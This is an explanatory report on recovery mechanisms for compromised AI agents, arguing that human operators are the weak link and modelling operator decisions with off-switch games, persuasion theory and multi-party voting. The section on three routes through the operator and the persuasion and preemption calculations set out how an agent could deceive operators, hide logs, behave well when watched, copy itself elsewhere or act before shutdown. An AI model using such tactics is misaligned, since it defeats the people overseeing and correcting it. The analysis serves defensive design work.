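# The human operator as the weak point of an unalterable recovery mechanism

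## How an unalterable recovery mechanism works and where it depends on people

An AI agent is a program, typically built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by reading files and web pages, running commands, sending messages and keeping notes for later sessions. An agent is compromised if it no longer acts for the people who run it, whether because an attacker planted instructions in a page it read, a fault corrupted its memory, or it is pursuing aims of its own. A recovery mechanism stops a compromised agent and returns its system to a known good state, for example by cutting the power and reinstalling everything from a clean copy.

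A compromised agent may hold wide permissions on the machine where it runs, so engineers try to make the recovery mechanism unalterable, meaning that the agent cannot modify, disable or erase it, whatever software privileges the agent gains. Engineers have good tools for this, many of them older than AI agents. But most of these mechanisms do nothing until somebody starts them. An operator, meaning a person on whose judgement or action recovery depends, has to see that something is wrong and choose to act. An agent that cannot alter the mechanism may still be able to influence the operator.

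### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

Much of the engineering comes from work on firmware, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as software written into a device's nonvolatile memory, where it survives a loss of power. The May 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2017), which NIST replaced with a final version a year later, bases the defence of firmware on three principles. Protection keeps unauthorized changes out, chiefly by accepting only updates that carry a valid digital signature. Detection finds the changes that got in anyway. Recovery restores the firmware and its critical settings to a sound state, either because detection has found corruption or because someone with authority forces it. Detection and recovery are included because Regenscheid expects protection to fail sometimes.

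All of this needs a starting point that an intruder cannot have altered. Regenscheid calls it a root of trust, a small element that everything else relies on and that must be trustworthy because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. The simplest way to secure it is to make it immutable. Designers can put the boot code, the first instructions a processor runs after power-on, into read-only memory, where no later program can rewrite it. When recovery begins, the root of trust launches a second element, which works out the right sequence of steps and launches the elements that perform them. Software that runs under the operating system, including an AI agent with full administrator rights, must not be able to interfere with any part of this chain, and the firmware must treat anything such software sends it as untrusted.

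Boot code needs a clean copy of the firmware to restore from. Manufacturers therefore keep a backup image apart from the working one, on a second memory chip or in a hidden partition of the drive. The backup can be small. *4.3 Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, a documentation page from the chip maker Microchip, describes a limited version of the firmware that can do little more than start an update back to full function. It also warns that the key used to sign a recovery image may disappear from the system when its owners rotate or revoke keys. The device could then fail to load a sound backup, so even an untouched backup needs people to maintain it.

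Some components are too simple to protect themselves. Under Regenscheid's scheme, another device with its own processor and firmware can protect them over a secure channel. A server's management controller is a familiar example of a separate controller. It can reset the main machine from outside, and the agent runs on a processor that has no authority over the controller.

The crudest measure is to cut the power or unplug the network. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that this works well in many settings, above all for a model on known hardware. But a power cut only stops the agent, and someone still has to restore the system afterwards. A network cut leaves the agent running on whatever it can reach locally. For robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, recommend hardware that blocks unsafe commands as the machine executes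 them.

The last part is the trigger, the act or event that starts recovery. Regenscheid distinguishes fully automated recovery, recovery that starts by itself but needs a person partway through, and manual recovery, which a person has to start. Automation is faster when an attack hits many machines at once. Some owners still prefer manual recovery because an administrator then learns that something is wrong, decides what happens next and can save evidence for later analysis.

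Malware must not be able to activate or block a manual recovery trigger by pretending to be the administrator. Regenscheid's answer is "unambiguous physical presence", which a dedicated button or a jumper on the circuit board can establish but a remote console cannot. This stops malware from impersonating a person, but malware can still give a real person a reason to avoid using the trigger.

### Protected backups in a test on AI agents

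*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of these ideas on AI agents. A self-hosted agent runs on its user's own machine and keeps its memory, instructions and configuration there as ordinary files. It has to update some of those files to do its work, so an attacker who has misled the agent can corrupt them through the agent's legitimate permissions. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has already succeeded and ask what the operating system can still do.

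Three of the controls tested blocked all six ways of altering the agent's main memory file, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. The remaining option is to restore the files after they have been altered.

In the recovery experiment, the team backed up the agent's workspace at the end of a session, added one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then ordered a restore. They kept the backup either in storage belonging to a separate, protected account or under the agent's own account, and the attack either corrupted only the files or also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. Backups in both places survived when the attack corrupted only the files, but only the protected backup survived when the attack also targeted backups. The team then repeated the protected restore against eight attacks, chosen to cover the kinds of agent file and the families of file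 operation in their catalogue, which range from overwriting and adding text to deleting files and changing permissions so that the agent can no longer read them. All eight restores returned the original files byte for byte, and the restored agent passed a separate health check.

Every successful restore in the comparison of storage types also erased one legitimate change, because the experimenters had inserted exactly one. To estimate how much a real restore would lose, they looked at 236 ordinary sessions without an attack. The median session changed one of the agent's own state files or groups of files, and the averages ranged from 0.15 in coding work to 2.09 in operations work, where the agent often adjusts its own settings. Going back a single session therefore loses little. Chen and colleagues decline to extend the numbers to longer gaps between backups, so the results don't show how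 much going back a month would lose.

Protected storage cannot determine how far back to restore. A recent backup may already contain the corruption, while restoring an older one loses good work. A trusted trigger, which may be a detector or an operator, has to choose the restore point.

For firmware, it is often reasonable to let a detector decide when to start recovery. Legitimate firmware changes rarely and its updates are signed, so a mismatch is good evidence of trouble. But an agent's memory changes all the time. The file-integrity checker in the study caught 52 of 55 attacks, but it also raised the alarm in 32 of 60 normal sessions, which were all the sessions where the agent had updated its own files. Two small decision-tree models gave only 3 false alarms in 60, but they could judge just 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15 and 13 of those, respectively. If the integrity checker triggered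 recovery automatically, it would start a false recovery, one where the agent was not compromised, in about half of normal sessions. Few organizations would tolerate that for long, so a person ends up reading the alarms.

### From the first sign to the restart

Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible course of an intervention as four steps: detect, understand, decide and intervene. In an organization, it helps to treat authorization as a fifth human step, between deciding and intervening, because the person who concludes that an agent must be stopped is often not the person who has the authority to order it.

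In an invented case, an agent that looks after a company's servers reads a planted instruction on a Friday night and starts copying customer records to an outside address. The company has a management controller the agent cannot alter and a clean backup it cannot erase.

Someone first has to notice the outgoing traffic, which appears as a line on a chart or perhaps as one alert among forty. The engineer on duty then has to interpret it, and a large overnight transfer looks much like a scheduled backup. If she suspects the agent, she has to decide whether the suspicion justifies stopping it even though it also keeps the payment system running. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The engineer may then need authorization from a manager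 who is asleep, or from several people if the company uses multi-party authorization. Finally, someone has to reach the controller, choose the backup, and find any other copies of the agent that are still running.

These steps can overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that no one has to wait for a full explanation before shutting the system down. Recovery can still fail at any step.

The cost of having several stages is easy to work out. Let *s* be the probability that the switch works when someone uses it, and *p*₁ to *p*₅ the probabilities that the five human stages succeed in time. If the stages are independent, recovery happens with probability

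*s* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If the switch never fails (*s* = 1) and each of the five human stages succeeds 90% of the time, recovery succeeds in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The 90% figure is illustrative, not measured, but the human stages would still limit recovery at any other success rate below 100%. Replacing a 99% reliable switch with a perfect one raises the total from about 58.5% to 59%. For the whole chain to reach 90%, each human stage would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

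Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. If the same bad nights spoiled all five stages together, the chain would work 90% of the time; if the failures never coincided, it would work only 50% of the time. What should worry a designer more is that the individual rates are not fixed. Suppose that something on the operators' screens cuts the chance of noticing from 90% to 10% and leaves the other four stages as good as before. Recovery then happens in under 7% of cases. (The calculation also presumes that the agent keeps running until people act, which would not hold under recovery by default, where recovery starts unless people keep approving continued operation.)

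After recovery, someone must still decide whether and how to restart the agent. Regenscheid, writing about firmware, gives two reasons to take this decision seriously. The version that a recovery policy prescribes may be the one the attacker got into, so restoring it invites the same attack and starts a cycle of attack and recovery. Overwriting the corrupted image may also destroy the evidence of how the attack worked. In the invented case, the company could have the agent running again by Saturday noon and reading the same web page, and no one would be able to find out which page it was.

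### Three routes through the operator

So far the agent in the example has done nothing about its operators. It follows a planted instruction, and any failures in the stages come from tiredness and ambiguity. But an agent with situational awareness knows what it is, who oversees it and what they can do to it. It might work out that it cannot alter the controller or the backups, and that both stay idle until a person acts. It would then have three options.

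One is influence, which means trying to change what the operators believe or want. The agent might describe the transfer as a routine backup, or tell the engineer that a shutdown now would corrupt the payment records. Influence can affect interpreting, deciding and authorizing, because people weigh reasons at these stages and may ask the agent for some of them. The agent can also persuade the person sent to carry out the order to wait. Influence is possible again at the restart, when the agent or a fresh copy of it may give an account of what went wrong. It has the least effect on noticing, although an agent could keep an operator busy with something else.

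Concealment hides the evidence that would lead operators to start recovery. The agent could delete log entries, spread the transfer thinly over several weeks, or behave well whenever it believes that someone is watching. This first makes a problem harder to notice, and then harder to interpret, since an operator who does catch a sign finds nothing to back it up. Deciding on recovery and authorizing it also become harder, because the people responsible usually rely on the same records. An operator who does not know when the corruption began also cannot tell which backups are clean.

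In preemptive action, the agent acts early because it expects to be stopped later. If it is quick enough, it does not need to mislead anybody. It might send the records out in the first minute, start a copy of itself on a rented machine, or make other services depend on it so that a shutdown becomes disruptive. The first two actions finish before the recovery sequence does, and their effect appears at the carrying-out stage, when the operators press the right button but recover less than they expected. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that stopping the source of a harm may leave its earlier consequences in place. Growing dependence works more slowly and affects the decision, because it makes a shutdown more disruptive before anyone has thought of ordering one.

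An agent can combine these routes, and outside observers can find it hard to distinguish them from each other or from ordinary error. For example, a misleading explanation influences the person who hears it and also hides information from everyone who would otherwise have looked further. Agents could in principle use these routes, but that doesn't show that any existing agent does or that operators would give way.

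All of this assumes that the read-only memory cannot be rewritten, the controller accepts commands only from its operators, and the power switch cuts the power. Real equipment can fall short of this, and even the storage that did so well in the experiment was not strictly out of the agent's reach. Chen and colleagues protected it with a separate account on the same machine and assumed that the operating system's kernel, which keeps accounts separate, was not compromised. An agent that took over the kernel could erase those backups as easily as its own files, without having to deceive anyone.

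## What formal models say about one operator facing a better-informed agent

Suppose the equipment works and recovery depends on one operator, who usually knows less than the agent about what the agent has been doing. Researchers have modeled situations like this as mathematical games, which specify the players, what each of them knows, the choices open to them and the value of each outcome. They can then prove which choices give the highest payoff. These proofs can't show how often anything happens in a real company, and they apply only as far as their assumptions hold. Most importantly here, the best-known models of switching off an AI agent assume that the agent and the human have the same payoff, whereas a compromised agent no longer acts for its operators.

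### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, which may be positive or negative, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive *U* if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not.

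In an invented example, the robot believes an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative. Waiting helps because the robot learns something about *U* from the human's choice. If the switch went off at random, as it might in a lightning storm, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to wait.

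The result holds only if the robot is unsure and the human chooses well. A robot that is certain of *U* learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. If the human in the invented example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, however much is at stake, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, which falls below 4 when *e* exceeds one third. Above that threshold, a robot with no aim except the human's good would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a milder error, in which the human goes wrong mainly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes.

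This is relevant to agents compromised by a fault. An agent with a corrupted memory may still aim at its operators' good while being confident of something false, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. But an agent made so unsure that it doubts the value of everything it might do is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

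If the mechanism is unalterable, the agent cannot disable the switch, but it can still act at once, which in this game means going ahead in any way before the human has decided.

### Shared aims but different information

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to her choice, unlike an engineer on the night shift. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the common payoff and the rational human but lets each player see only part of the situation.

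Their first example is the File Deletion Game, in which a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

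| Operating system (only the human knows) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human learns nothing from the request. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = +2. The pair earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = +1 over the four equally likely cases.

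The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The payoffs in the four cases are +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of +7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. An assistant that shares all her aims therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

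Part of the general picture is simple. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without loss, and that if the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. One might conclude that an assistant will defer more to a better-informed human. A variant of the game shows that this is wrong. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

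| Operating system (the human sees some or all of the number) | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. The pair then earns 4/3 on average, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still waited every time.

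This happens because an assistant that asks only about type B code reveals, by asking, which type it has. As long as the human cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1, this hint does not help her, because she would refuse on both anyway. Once she can tell them apart, the hint lets her refuse in the case that loses 5 and agree in the neighbouring case that gains 3. But the hint only works if the assistant stops asking about type A. In this game, better information gives the pair a better plan that involves less waiting, but in other games the better plan involves more.

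Communication can have the same effect. If one player can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely decide alone. But Garber and colleagues construct games with a narrower channel in which one additional message takes the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

How often an agent asks for permission is therefore not a measure of how safe it is. A sound agent might ask less after its operators get better displays. Asking less could still leave people worse off, as Garber and colleagues note, because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what they care about. Their model also assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the players meet only once and that both know the rules of the game.

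### When a helpful agent filters what the operator sees

Waiting is useful only if the operator can see enough to decide well, and an agent often controls part of what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever make her observations less informative. They count an action as interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and left her better informed.

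Such an assistant may interfere to pass on something it cannot say. In one example, the human asks her computer for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows that some versions won't work with her other software but has no way of telling her, so its best option is to delete those versions from the list. The assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants, for instance by misdescribing two machines so that her choice between them reveals which kind she prefers.

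Human error gives the agent another motive to withhold information. Suppose the human must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual would tell her the exact values, while a short summary would tell her only which setting is better. In this model, she errs more often when the options are close in value. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0, and at the error rate in the paper's example she earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time, so she errs more often and earns about 3.86 on average.

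This makes concealment harder to recognize. An operator who finds that an agent has left lines out of a log cannot conclude from that alone that the agent is compromised. Organizations can remove some of the innocent explanations, though. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer needs to edit the list if it can send the human a message, and no longer needs to misdescribe the machines if each can message the other. A company could forbid its agents to edit operational records and have them put their comments in a separate note. An edited record would then be better evidence of trouble, but people would have to read the notes and might misunderstand them.

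Emmons and colleagues also show that if the human knows the assistant's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation, her beliefs can stay calibrated even while it interferes. Of the claims she gives a 30% probability, about 30% turn out to be true. Interference leaves her less certain but not systematically wrong. This also holds if she only has accurate odds over the policies the assistant might be following. But compromise can change an agent's policy without warning. An operator who still interprets its reports as if they came from the old policy, and gives no weight to the new one, loses this protection.

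### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows the human to behave in any way, rationally or not. In its model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent responds, and the system either stops or keeps running. Carey and Everitt look for conditions that guarantee the human does not lose on average, relative to a neutral level of zero.

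In one formal model, an agent is obedient if the system shuts down whenever the human requests it. The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her on average than stopping it, given her information and the agent's actual behavior. The agent is cautious if stopping it would not leave her below the neutral level. If the agent is obedient and cautious and also ensures that the human is vigilant, she cannot end up below that level on average.

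In these terms, an unalterable recovery mechanism provides only obedience. The model covers this case because it lets a request stop the system directly, as when somebody pulls the plug. Vigilance still depends on the operator, and an agent can undermine it by threatening or deceiving the operator or by withholding information. Caution fails when the agent makes itself indispensable, because even a fully vigilant operator may then be right to leave it running.

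Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a strong form of human control. Under this form of control, the agent leaves the human at least as well off as shutdown would, even if she changes her mind about what she wants, provided the change does not make her less vigilant. The guarantee requires that she is certain to be vigilant. If she might lapse even once, there are circumstances in which she loses because she failed to stop the agent. An operator who knows very little can meet the requirement by requesting shutdown every time, but this causes many false recoveries. An operator who knows more about what the agent will do needs fewer interruptions.

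People may also be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits rather than tell it to shut down (Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

### What changes when the aims are opposed

The off-switch games and the model of observation interference all assume that the agent and the human share the same payoff. Without a shared payoff, the agent loses its reason to wait for the human's decision. In the invented example, suppose a compromised agent gains 1 whenever its action goes ahead, whatever the action does to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 to the agent, while waiting is worth only 0.8, because there is a 0.8 chance that she agrees. Her refusal might reveal that the action is harmful, but the harm does not affect the agent's payoff.

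The theorem about deference therefore offers no reassurance about an agent that an attacker has turned against its operator. Even if such an agent cannot disable the mechanism or finish before the operator decides, it can still try to make her more likely to let it continue.

### How far an agent can mislead a rational operator

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to calculate the limit of a sender's influence over a receiver's action when the sender controls the information she gets. In the main example, a prosecutor who wants convictions faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts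 60% of defendants, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent and its operator. The numbers here are only illustrative. An operator thinks it 70% likely that an agent is compromised. She starts recovery if the evidence leaves that probability above 50%, and otherwise holds off. The agent controls a report, such as a message or a log whose level of detail it sets, that reads either "all clear" or "alarm". The report always reads "all clear" if the agent is sound, and does so with probability *x* if the agent is compromised.

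A sound agent's "all clear" makes up 0.3 of all cases, and a compromised agent's makes up 0.7*x*. The operator holds off as long as an "all clear" is no more likely to come from a compromised agent than from a sound one, which means

0.7*x* ≤ 0.3, or *x* ≤ 3/7.

At *x* = 3/7, she sees "all clear" in 30% + 30% = 60% of cases and holds off in all of them. Half of those cases, or 30% of the total, are real compromises. In the other 40% of cases she sees "alarm" and correctly starts recovery. No reporting rule would make her hold off more often.

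The operator holds no false belief. She knows the rule, and after an "all clear" she correctly puts the chance of compromise at 50%. She also counts as vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. In a hundred cases, a colleague who ignores the report and starts recovery every time catches all 70 compromises and causes 30 false recoveries. The operator who reads the report causes no false recoveries but misses 30 compromises. Each makes 30 mistakes, and both kinds count equally under a 50% threshold, so by that standard the report leaves her no worse off. The difference is large for the agent, which faces recovery in 40 cases instead of 100.

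Most organizations would probably consider a missed compromise the worse mistake. If it costs *L* and a false recovery costs *F*, recovery is worth starting once the probability of compromise exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*). A 50% threshold fits equal costs, and a 10% threshold fits a missed compromise that costs nine times as much as a false recovery. For a threshold *t*, the agent has to keep 0.7*x*/(0.3 + 0.7*x*) at or below *t*. Rearranged, this limits missed compromises to

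0.7*x* ≤ 0.3 × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The limit is 30% of cases at *t* = 0.5 and about 3.3% (0.3 × 1/9) at *t* = 0.1. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge and likewise finds that persuasion becomes less effective.

An organization can make a low threshold affordable by making false recoveries cheap, for example through frequent backups.

Suppose the operator also has a detector that the agent cannot influence, which catches a share *d* of compromises and never raises a false alarm. It reduces the number she misses only if *d* is more than 4/7, about 57%. She starts recovery when the detector sounds and otherwise reads the agent's report as before, so missed compromises now make up 0.7(1 − *d*)*x* of all cases. The limit is still 0.3, and the agent can reach it by reporting "all clear" more often. If the detector catches half of all compromises, the agent raises *x* from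 3/7 to 6/7, and the operator misses as many as before. Once *d* passes 4/7, the agent is already reporting "all clear" every time and cannot compensate further. With a detector that catches 80%, missed compromises fall to 14% of cases.

| The operator starts recovery above | She holds off in | Missed compromises, as a share of all cases | The detector helps once it catches more than |
|---|---|---|---|
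| 50% | 60% of cases | 30% | 57% of compromises |
| 25% | 40% of cases | 10% | 86% of compromises |
| 10% | 33% of cases | 3.3% | 95% of compromises |

The detector does so little because this operator is already very suspicious. She puts the chance of compromise at 70%, so she would start recovery even if a mediocre detector raised no alarm, and only the agent's report persuades her to hold off. An operator who starts at 5% holds off by default, and the agent does best by revealing nothing. A detector that catches half of compromises then reduces the ones she misses from 5% of cases to 2.5%. Most operators on an ordinary night are probably closer to 5% than to 70%, so the calculation is not an argument against detectors.

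### What the persuasion calculation assumes

The operator has to know the reporting rule, and the agent has to keep to it. The rule makes a compromised agent raise the alarm against itself in 4/7 of cases, so if it could break the rule undetected, it would always report "all clear" instead. A rational operator would expect this, ignore the report and start recovery every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can never gain more from another form of communication than from a binding rule, so the 60% in the example is the most any agent could achieve against this operator.

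A rule can bind if it takes effect before anyone knows whether the agent is compromised, as when an agent that manages its own logging sets the level of detail months in advance. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies rules that bind only some of the time. In its example, a central bank sends a firm either its official report or, with some probability, a message chosen by a political leader, and the firm cannot tell which it received. In the operator's case, a compromised agent could replace up to 3/7 of its reports with "all clear" and adjust the rest to compensate. If it replaced more than that, the operator would stop believing any of the reports.

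The agent also needs to know the operator's initial suspicion and her threshold. If it sets *x* even slightly above 3/7, she starts recovery in every case. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is and must infer it from the court's conviction rate. An agent might similarly see how often its operators step in but not know what they believe, so operators gain something by keeping their thresholds private.

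Finally, the model assumes that the operator is rational, which is the assumption most likely to fail in the agent's favour. Little (2023), in an overview of formal work on persuasion, restricts the analysis to people who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An operator who believes every "all clear" sets no limit on *x*, so the agent can report it every time. She then misses all 70 compromises in a hundred cases, instead of 30 of them. Experiments are needed to establish how closely real people resemble either operator, and requiring several people to agree changes the numbers again.

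### Acting before recovery can come

An agent that expects operators to stop it may act first instead of trying to persuade them. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expects AI systems with almost any definite objective "to act preemptively to preserve their own existence", since a system that is off cannot pursue its objective. If the mechanism is unalterable, the agent can't protect itself in the most direct way, by disabling it, but it can still carry out its other plans sooner.

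A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows what this means for recovery. A compromised agent can attempt some harm now, such as sending out customer records, and succeed with probability *a*. Or it can prepare first and succeed later with a higher probability *b*, provided recovery does not come before then. Recovery comes first with probability *r*. Waiting therefore succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)*b*, and the agent does better to act now if

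*a* > (1 − *r*)*b*.

Let *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. The agent acts at once when 1 − *r* is below *a*/*b*, which here means *r* is above 2/3. Waiting succeeds 60% of the time with no prospect of recovery, 30% at *r* = 0.5, and 20% at *r* = 2/3. At *r* = 0.9 it would succeed only 6% of the time, so the agent acts at once and succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent responds this way, better recovery cannot reduce the chance of harm below *a*.

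Recovery still cuts the chance of harm from 60% to 20%, so it is worth having even against an agent that reacts to it. The agent's early attempt also fails four times in five, and a failed attempt may expose the agent.

The agent chooses by its own estimate of *r*, which may be wrong. If recovery would come first 90% of the time but the agent puts the chance at 30%, it waits, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 is more than the 0.2 chance of success from acting at once. It then succeeds only 6% of the time. The opposite error also helps the operators. If recovery would come first only 30% of the time but the agent puts the chance at 90%, it acts at once and succeeds 20% of the time, when waiting would have raised that to 42%. In this model the chance of harm is greatest when the agent judges its operators correctly, which is a reason to keep response times and recovery procedures out of any files the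 agent can read. The model leaves out deterrence. An agent with something to lose might make no attempt if it knew that recovery was likely to come first.

Together, the two illustrations show how making the operator harder to persuade can help less than expected. With a 50% threshold, the operator starts recovery in 40 of every 70 compromises, so *r* is about 0.57. The agent waits and succeeds in about 26% of compromises. A 10% threshold raises *r* to about 0.95. If the agent still waited, it would succeed in about 3% of compromises, but it acts at once instead and succeeds in 20%, so most of the expected improvement disappears.

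To go lower, an organization has to reduce *a*, which depends on what the agent can do before anyone has time to notice. Narrow permissions, mandatory delays on large transfers, and hardware that blocks unsafe commands all reduce it.

Conitzer considers changing the agent's aims instead. Designers would make being shut down the AI's primary goal and useful work its second-best one, and would put an off switch where only a dangerously capable system could reach it. A system that became capable enough to cause alarm would then use the switch and have no reason to race against recovery. Conitzer lists many doubts about the idea, including that training might produce a system that only appears to have this goal. An attacker who can replace an agent's goals could also replace this one.

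## The arithmetic of requiring several people to agree

If one operator can start recovery alone, an agent has to mislead only that person, who can also start recovery by mistake or out of malice. Multi-party authorization requires several people to agree. A common form is the *k*-of-*n* rule, under which any *k* of *n* named people can authorize recovery.

If recovery requires votes from *k* of *n* people, raising *k* makes a false recovery harder to start but a real one easier to block. Anyone who wants to start a false recovery must win over *k* people. An agent that wants to block a real one must keep *n* − *k* + 1 people from acting, which leaves one too few to approve it. In a group of seven, an agent must stop six people if recovery requires two votes, but only two people if it requires six.

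### Dividing a key among several people

A written rule that three people must agree does not stop one of them from acting alone if that person holds the password. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a mathematical way to enforce the rule. It starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open it. With ordinary locks, every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock, and each of the other six must carry the key to that lock. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

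Shamir's replacement is a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1. For *k* = 2 the curve is a straight line, the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on it. It takes two points to determine the line and recover the secret. For *k* = 3 the curve is a parabola.

Shamir keeps only the remainders after division by a prime number, so that too few points reveal nothing about the secret. With the prime 11, the secret 5 and the line 5 + 3*x*, the first three people receive 8, 0 and 3. The holder of the 8 can draw exactly one line from her point to each of the eleven possible secrets, so all eleven remain equally likely.

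Shamir applies the scheme to a company that signs its cheques digitally. When any three executives insert their cards, the signing device rebuilds the key, signs one cheque, and destroys the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. A recovery controller could also demand three cards, and an agent that stole one would gain nothing. The company can also issue new pieces of the key without changing the key itself, and stolen old pieces cannot be combined with the new ones.

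If *n* = 2*k* − 1, as in a four-of-seven rule, the group can lose three pieces and still recover the key, while an opponent who steals three of the remaining four cannot. Shamir points out that the choice of *k* and *n* also gives a large enough minority the power to block. That power is a useful protection when the key spends money, but when the key stops a compromised agent, a blocking minority lets the agent keep running. The mathematics guarantees only that *k* people handed over their pieces, not that they understood the situation.

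### Different thresholds for stopping and restarting

An organization can set one threshold for restricting an agent and another for lifting the restrictions. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose this for a system that confines dangerous AI models. Any three of its seven administrators can tighten a model's isolation, but at least five must agree to relax it.

Any three of the seven administrators can tighten, but relaxing takes five. An agent that wants to prevent tightening must therefore keep 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 administrators from acting, and to get relaxation it must persuade five to agree. The two numbers match because the thresholds add up to one more than the size of the group. This also prevents the administrators from splitting into one camp large enough to tighten and another large enough to relax. If four could relax, three administrators might keep stopping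 the model while the other four kept restarting it.

Preventing tightening is still easier than securing relaxation, which needs five people to act. The agent can block tightening if five people don't act, and some of them may be inactive already. If two administrators are on leave and two are undecided, the agent has to hold back only one more.

Mickens and colleagues add a heartbeat, a signal that the administrators' console and the hardware supervising the model send each other at regular intervals. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline, powering down and disconnecting its cables. An agent therefore gains nothing by cutting the line between the administrators and its hardware. But a machine sends the heartbeat, and would keep sending it even if all seven administrators were asleep or deceived. A failed console would also take a properly working system offline.

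Mickens and colleagues describe the voting rules as a "bias towards safety" that should hold even if an agent manipulates some administrators. How well it holds depends on how people vote as well as on the thresholds.

### How likely a group is to act

Suppose that each operator fails to act in 30% of real compromises, and that each wrongly votes for recovery in 5% of the cases where somebody raises the question about a sound agent. These rates are illustrative, and for now the operators' errors are independent. If each person votes for recovery with probability *p*, the group starts it with probability

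Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*.

| Who must agree | Recovery when the agent is compromised | False recovery when it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 70% | 5% |
| Both of two | 49% | 0.25% |
| Either of two | 91% | 9.75% |
| Three of seven | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Five of seven | 64.7% | less than 0.001% |
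| Any one of seven | 99.98% | 30% |
| All seven | 8.2% | practically never |

Requiring two people to agree, a common safeguard elsewhere, makes recovery less likely than leaving the decision to one person. Requiring any three of seven people to agree is more reliable than a single operator, both at recovering when needed and at avoiding mistaken recovery, because recovery can go ahead without four of them, and three would have to make the same mistake to trigger it wrongly.

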